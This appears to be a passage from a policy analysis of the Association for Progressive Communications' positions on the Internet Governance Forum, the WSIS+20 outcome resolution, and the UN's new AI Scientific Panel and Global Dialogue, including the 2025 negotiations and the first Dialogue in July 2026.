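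APC's own criticisms of the IGF damage its case more than the point about decisions does. In December 2024, APC wrote that the forum lacked the capacity to deal consistently with governments and needed better ways to communicate its results to policymakers and respond to their needs. It also said the forum needed a strategic vision in place of ad hoc partnerships. The IGF's Leadership Panel, created by the Secretary-General, might have helped. In its comments on the Zero Draft, APC valued the panel's work but said it had "not sufficiently raised awareness of the IGF among member states". APC proposed a full review of the forum's leadership once the mandate was permanent.

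The IGF has no formal power, so it can only work by persuading people who do. If many governments barely notice it, as APC suggests, it is failing to do that. More staff and better leadership could help, but they would not guarantee that ministers listen.

APC says it worked with Sweden's foreign ministry and a UN expert on free expression towards a 2012 Human Rights Council resolution, which established that people's offline rights also apply online. Civil society helped to develop the idea, and the council, where only states vote, gave it authority. This suggests that the two kinds of forum work best in sequence, though one case is weak evidence.

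Researchers could get better evidence by sampling proposals from both the IGF and the Dialogue and checking whether they appear in later laws, UN resolutions and company policies. The IGF's record is already long enough for this, but the Dialogue will need several years.

### Who is heard in each venue?

APC concedes much of the developing-country complaint. It says the multistakeholder approach strengthened civil society's claim to take part in decisions but also contributed, "even if only partially", to large technology companies' "capture of the WSIS narrative". Mobile operators, for example, persuaded policymakers that their services were the ultimate answer to gaps in access. Regulators became preoccupied with auctions of high-end spectrum and the promise of 5G, when they could have required operators to provide free 2G access. Governments also assumed that private investment would be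 enough and put too little public money into digital equality. APC adds that the multistakeholder approach gave legitimacy to the "misguided notion" that global internet companies could adequately regulate themselves.

The same thing could easily happen with AI. Developers know more about their systems than the other participants do, and they have an interest in presenting wider use of their products as the way to close the gap between countries.

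Companies can still influence an intergovernmental forum. The telecoms operators in APC's account succeeded by lobbying governments and regulators, which they can do whether or not they take part in UN talks. Camelli and de Mooij want technology companies included as "active stakeholders" because nobody can evaluate the most advanced models without their cooperation. They also warn that small states may end up negotiating with firms as well as other governments.

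Giving every state a seat also does not give every population a voice. APC describes governments that shut down the internet, monitor their citizens and criminalise free expression. People who live under them may have no one to speak for them in a meeting of states. The coalition's demand for half the speaking time is partly a response to this, but without further rules on which non-governmental speakers get that time, companies could take most of it.

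*The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), a page from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, reports that the first Dialogue drew more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants. These figures do not resolve the matter because they do not show which participants the others listened to. A useful comparison would record speaking time at the IGF and the Dialogue by region, sector and source of funding, and check whose proposals reached each forum's written results.

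### Do parallel bodies cost poorer countries more than they gain?

The Global Digital Rights Coalition applies APC's complaint about duplication to the situation of marginalised communities, which often lack the money and language skills to follow several processes at once.

The developing-country governments that APC worries about have mostly backed the new bodies. The G77 welcomed the panel's appointment and regretted that anyone had called a vote. Its members know their own budgets better than APC does, so their support is evidence that they expect the gains to exceed the costs. The evidence is not very strong, because voting for a body costs almost nothing and the bills for staff and travel come later.

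CIC's researchers also recognise the problem. They count 2,220 AI governance initiatives worldwide as of November 2025 and say the overlap is hardest on states with limited capacity. They hope the Dialogue will bring order to these initiatives, but it could do so only if governments then merged or dropped some of them. Otherwise, it would add to the meetings governments have to attend.

APC's objection about cost has little force against the Scientific Panel and a good deal more against the Dialogue. A government can read the panel's report without sending anyone to a meeting, and a shared assessment is far cheaper than setting up a national testing institute. The coalition itself cites the UN's climate science panel as a useful model. By contrast, anyone who wants to influence the Dialogue has to prepare and attend. The first Dialogue took place in the same week as the WSIS Forum, which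 spared delegates a second journey, but the next one is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

Neither side has compared what small delegations put into each process with what they get out of it. A survey of perhaps twenty such delegations could record the staff days and travel money they spend on each, and any usable advice, funding for skills and computing, or changes to agreed texts they gain. If most of the benefit came from the panel, governments could keep it and move the Dialogue's discussions into an existing meeting. If delegations gained more from the Dialogue than from the IGF or the WSIS Forum, APC's case for concentrating on the older venues would be much weaker.

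## What the General Assembly adopted and what happened in 2026

Governments made no cost comparison of this kind before deciding how the WSIS forums and the AI bodies would relate to each other. In resolution 80/173, the outcome document of the WSIS+20 review, the UN General Assembly made the IGF permanent but kept the forum's focus on internet governance. It left international discussion of AI mainly to the two bodies it had created in August 2025.

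### The closed negotiations

The review nearly failed in its last week, according to CircleID's *WSIS+20: A Small Light of Hope in a Darkening Political Landscape*. Governments began the final negotiations on 9 December 2025, working from the second revision of the text (Rev2). Two days later they had bracketed most of its 127 paragraphs as disputed. The co-facilitators then circulated a third revision under a "silence procedure", in which a text stands unless a government objects by a deadline. Several governments objected to a total of 55 paragraphs, and the United States said it could not support the document. A fourth revision also failed. The Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, then produced a compromise overnight, which governments received on 16 December, as the high-level meeting opened.

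APC sent its comments on Rev2 on 10 December, when governments were already going through the text line by line. Nobody from outside government could enter the room, even to observe, so APC needed a government to take up its proposals.

APC's influence is difficult to trace. The Zero Draft alone drew more than 100 written comments, and on most points where the final text matches an APC request, governments or other groups wanted the same thing. The table therefore compares APC's requests with the final text but does not show who caused any match.

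| What APC asked for | What the Assembly adopted | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| A permanent IGF | The IGF "shall be made a permanent forum of the United Nations" | In full |
| An IGF for "internet and digital governance-related public policy issues" | A platform for "Internet governance issues, including emerging issues" | Not at all |
| A statement that internet governance covers "both technical and public policy issues" | The Tunis definition, as in Rev2, without the extra statement | Not at all |
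| The IGF named beside the WSIS Forum in the chapter on the WSIS framework | A paragraph on the WSIS Forum only | Not at all |
| A larger part for WSIS bodies in following up the Global Digital Compact | "Coherence" between the two, a joint road map and a chance to contribute to the 2027 review | In part |
| A multistakeholder task force on financing | An "internal task force" of UN agencies, convened by ITU | In part |

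### A permanent forum with the same subject

According to CircleID, nobody challenged the proposal to make the IGF permanent. In its comments on the Zero Draft, the Association for Progressive Communications proposed that the text also state a wider scope for the IGF. It argued that this would answer governments' worries about duplication by showing them that a forum for digital policy already existed. It proposed similar wording in three paragraphs, but the Assembly adopted none of it.

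The Assembly did change its description of the IGF. Rev2, which the United Nations (2025) published on 3 December, described it as a "unique and global" platform. The final text uses "primary" instead, as governments had in the Compact. This gives the IGF slightly more status but leaves its subject the same. The Assembly also kept a sentence from Rev2 about involving developing countries in IGF discussions of "emerging technologies", so the IGF can go on discussing AI.

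The Association for Progressive Communications (2025) objected that Rev2 implied internet governance was "limited to technical issues". The objection seems overstated, because Rev2 already quoted the Tunis definition, which covers how people use the internet. APC also wanted an explicit sentence on this, based on suggestions from IT for Change and another contributor. The Assembly left that sentence out but kept the definition, so APC probably lost little in practice.

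APC also wanted the chapter on the WSIS framework to describe the IGF and the WSIS Forum as "complementary but distinct platforms". That chapter still doesn't mention the IGF, although elsewhere in the text the Assembly told the WSIS bodies to take the IGF's results into account.

Funding remains a problem. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to propose sustainable funding for the IGF during the Assembly's eightieth session, which ended in September 2026. The adopted text leaves out a phrase from Rev2 about combining core UN funds with voluntary contributions. According to Digital Watch, the UN Secretariat estimated at the adoption meeting that carrying out the resolution would cost $1,429,100. Of this, $1,266,400 is for UN DESA, which hosts the IGF secretariat, and includes funding for six posts. The Secretariat warned that the money depends on the UN having enough cash.

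### From "integration" to "coherence"

The most important change for APC's argument came after Rev2. That draft called for "integration" between WSIS and the Compact, and tasked the CSTD with assessing progress in aligning the two sets of commitments and advising ECOSOC on it. The Secretary-General's report on WSIS, due every two years, would also have covered the Compact. These provisions came close to APC's December 2024 request that the CSTD oversee follow-up to both agreements.

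In the final text, "integration" became "coherence", and the Assembly removed the CSTD's new task and the Compact updates. The United States objected to references to the Compact, so it may have pressed for these cuts, but governments negotiated them in private.

Some links between WSIS and the Compact survived. The Assembly asked the UN Group on the Information Society, which coordinates UN agencies' digital work, to draw up a joint road map for both and present it to the CSTD in 2026. The CSTD, the IGF and the agencies responsible for the action lines can also contribute to the Assembly's 2027 review of the Compact. Governments may decide then whether the AI panel and dialogue continue, so the WSIS bodies will have a chance to comment on the future of both. These links are useful, but they provide much less than regular oversight.

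The Assembly also adopted APC's concern about duplication almost as a principle. It called for "avoiding wasteful duplication of resources and decision-making processes", and recognised that developing countries face financial and technical barriers to taking part. Rev2 contained similar wording, and ECOSOC had raised duplication earlier in the year. Governments evidently thought they could address duplication by coordinating separate bodies.

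### The financing task force

In its comments on the Zero Draft, APC asked for a task force "anchored in the WSIS architecture" to look at public finance, development bonds, tax revenue and changes to universal service funds, which pay for connections in places that companies find unprofitable. Rev1 only invited the Secretary-General to consider setting one up. At a consultation on 14 November, the Association for Progressive Communications (2025) asked governments to call for the task force to be set up.

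The Assembly's version is firmer in some ways. It invites ITU to establish the task force, which should make "concrete recommendations", monitor financial commitments and report to the CSTD in 2027. But the task force's members will be UN agencies working within existing resources, and banks, governments and civil society are not guaranteed a place.

Governments' positions explain this result better than APC's lobbying does. CircleID reports that the G77 and China treated the task force as non-negotiable, while the United States, the EU and the United Kingdom opposed an independent new institution.

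On a smaller point, APC also failed to persuade governments to restore a promise of "safeguarding employment rights and welfare" to the paragraph on automation and AI. The final paragraph says only that these technologies should "complement and augment human labour".

### What the AI paragraphs assign

The resolution has four paragraphs under the heading of AI, numbered 84 to 87. They divide the work as follows:

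- **WSIS bodies:** The agencies responsible for the action lines are to advise the UN's Inter-Agency Working Group on AI. The group will map the UN's programmes for building AI skills and capacity, then try to fill the gaps, partly through a fellowship for government officials.
- **The IGF:** It has no named task. Governments promise to use "existing United Nations and multi-stakeholder mechanisms" for building AI capacity, which could include the forum.
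- **The new AI bodies:** The resolution briefly restates what the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue are for. It adds only that the Inter-Agency Working Group is to report to the Dialogue on the mapping.

Governments sent most of the other follow-up reports in the resolution to the CSTD, including those on financing, the action lines and statistics. They sent the AI report to the Global Dialogue, which had not yet met. The count of 623 capacity-building initiatives presented there in July 2026 appears to be the result.

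This division conflicts with the broader reading of APC's 2025 proposal, in which the IGF and the WSIS Forum would host the UN's AI dialogues. It is compatible with the narrower reading, since the resolution doesn't prevent the older forums from holding their own AI dialogues. APC had also asked for an approach that recognises "continuities" between internet policy and the governance of data and AI, but the resolution treats the three subjects in separate chapters.

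The wording on the new bodies also became less enthusiastic. In Rev2, governments "reaffirm" the Compact's approach to AI and "welcome" the work to set up the panel. In the final text, they "note" both but still "welcome" the Dialogue. The changes had no legal effect on either body, because the Assembly had already created both in a separate resolution.

A WSIS body has a more substantial role in data governance, which affects AI because developers train models on data. The resolution notes that the CSTD has a working group on data governance, with members from inside and outside government. In *GSA Written submission to the UNGD April 2026* (2026), the Global South Alliance, a civil society network, asked the Global Dialogue to coordinate with that group as well as with WSIS, the IGF and the AI summits. The coalitions behind the Global Network Initiative read-out also wanted the Dialogue's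 work on data to match the group's.

### Gains, regrets and reservations

Anriette Esterhuysen presented APC's verdict to the Assembly on 17 December. APC's *Statement to the UN General Assembly WSIS+20 High-Level Meeting* lists as its first gain the continuation of WSIS "and its integration with the Global Digital Compact", which is generous given what governments had just removed. Other gains include the permanent IGF, stronger attention to human rights, recognition of community networks and a call for every action line to address gender equality.

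APC's two main regrets were the lack of a "serious framework" for financing and paragraph 101's call for governments to take part in the IGF, which APC thought applied only to developing countries. It wanted all governments to take part "on an equal footing".

Paragraph 101 is a compromise between governments that wanted their own track within the IGF, where they could negotiate recommendations, and the forum's supporters, who refused. The Assembly instead asked the IGF to broaden participation from developing countries by working towards "a dialogue among Governments with the participation of all stakeholders". APC's reading is plausible, but the phrase "among Governments" doesn't exclude rich ones. The IGF could probably open the dialogue to everyone without new wording from the Assembly.

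The Association for Progressive Communications (APC) did not list AI or the failed attempt to widen the IGF's scope among the gains or regrets, either in its statement or in its longer account of the outcome. It used its few minutes to return to inequality, pointing out that the figure of 74% of people online, which the Assembly also uses, includes anyone who has gone online even once in three months. A professional on Wall Street therefore counts the same as a farmer who buys a little data a few times a year. The omissions suggest that APC cared more about finance and access than about where the UN discusses AI.

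Governments also had complaints. Iraq, speaking for the G77 and China, regretted the absence of "common but differentiated responsibilities", the principle that all states share a problem but richer ones should do more about it. The group also wanted stronger language against unilateral sanctions, while the United States defended such sanctions. Saudi Arabia, Iran, Argentina and Nigeria distanced themselves from passages on subjects such as gender, sexual health or human rights, or said they would interpret those passages in their own way. India wanted the text to be more ambitious about carrying out the commitments but welcomed the AI fellowship.

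Iran, India, Israel and the G77 criticised the lack of transparency in the final negotiations. APC had asked in its Zero Draft comments for observers at all preparatory meetings and closed sessions only at the end, so these governments shared part of its concern. Apart from the American objection to the Scientific Panel, few of the reservations concerned AI.

### Who took part in the first Global Dialogue

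The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. The EU's diplomatic service gave higher figures.

Aneja and Gupta (2026), of the research organisation Digital Futures Lab, point out in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the United States stayed away or remained at the margins. They consider this important because American policy affects the AI industry and the choices of other governments.

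Organisers had consulted governments and others since January and received more than 1,500 written submissions. More than half came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group. Participation was wider than at many AI meetings, though Asia and Africa have more than three-quarters of the world's people. The submission counts do not measure how much each group influenced the organisers.

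According to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), governments were the only group whose submissions put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. APC's emphasis on digital equality is therefore closer to the governments' ranking than to most other groups', although capacity-building covers more than internet access. ITU also describes a consensus that the process should continue, but about a third of the submissions (more than 500) asked for this, so "strong support" would be a better description.

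The new Dialogue was more closely tied to WSIS than the debate over institutions suggests. ITU and UNESCO, which help to run the WSIS Forum, coordinated the Dialogue's secretariat. The Forum opened in Geneva on the same day as the Dialogue and also discussed AI. APC took part in a Forum session on indicators for gender equality in AI governance, and the Gender in Digital Coalition presented its principles for governing AI. But a delegate travelling alone could not attend both events at once.

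The UN describes the Dialogue ambiguously, saying that it "complements existing efforts" but also calling it a "universal home" for cooperation on AI governance. APC could quite easily accept a Dialogue that complements existing efforts, but a universal home would leave the IGF as one contributor among many.

### What the Dialogue produced

The formal result was a summary by the co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas in which they saw agreement emerging:

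- AI could do much for development if countries build their own capacity as well as gaining access, and weigh the risks.
- Gaps in connectivity, computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit, so closing them needs sustained investment.
- Governments and developers must consider human rights, especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and existing initiatives should fit together better.

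The first two are close to APC's position on inequality, and the fourth supports its case for coordination. But none mentions WSIS or the IGF, and all four are general enough that most participants could accept them without changing what they do.

Aneja and Gupta credit the Dialogue with bringing civil society's concerns about corporate power and inequality into a high-level intergovernmental meeting. But they think it did too little to address who is responsible for harm, and treated access to AI as desirable in itself. In their view, researchers and affected communities have already documented many of the harms, and the main need now is action, including mandatory disclosures and enforceable limits.

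Their criticism supports APC's warning about too many forums, but it also applies to the IGF, which has even less connection to binding decisions. They want the UN to give the Dialogue regular regional processes with dedicated resources. APC's allies would instead use the IGF's existing regional network, which would probably be cheaper.

### The joint statement

The sharpest demands came from two civil society coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance. The Forum, to which APC belongs, has 45 member organisations and the Alliance has 26, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*. APC published the coalitions' joint statement on 3 July, three days before the Dialogue opened.

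The coalitions argue that a handful of American and Chinese companies control AI while communities in the global South supply much of the labour, minerals, land, energy and water. The Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance asked the Dialogue to commit to five things:

- An end to "AI extractivism", with a precautionary approach to new systems and minimum standards for decent work.
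- Common but differentiated responsibilities in AI cooperation, including global commitments to pay for locally led AI infrastructure in the South.
- Corporate accountability, through a UN treaty on transnational companies and a moratorium on high-risk uses such as social scoring and remote biometric recognition.
- Rules on data that let countries pursue their own development and give communities rights over data about them.
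- A publicly owned source of computing power, which they compare to CERN, the European physics laboratory that many countries share.

The second demand is the principle that the G77 failed to get into the WSIS+20 outcome, applied to AI. The Dialogue had no power to grant most of the demands, and its mandate excludes autonomous weapons, which the coalitions also want to stop. Like the statement, the co-chairs' four points address unequal capacity, but they include neither the moratorium nor differentiated responsibilities.

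The coalitions used the new Dialogue to press for changes in the AI economy. They did not ask it to hand AI governance to WSIS or the IGF, and the joint statement mentions neither.

### The Nairobi IGF and the 2027 meetings

The IGF meets in Nairobi from 14 to 18 December 2026, its first annual meeting since the Assembly made it permanent. The meeting is an early opportunity to start the dialogue among governments that paragraph 101 calls for, and to connect the forum with the AI bodies. The Assembly's president appointed the next Dialogue's co-chairs, the ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis, on 16 October, two months before the Nairobi meeting. The civil society coalitions have asked the co-chairs to attend.

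The second Dialogue will take place in New York alongside a UN forum on science and technology for the Sustainable Development Goals, so it won't have the direct link with the WSIS Forum that the first had in Geneva.
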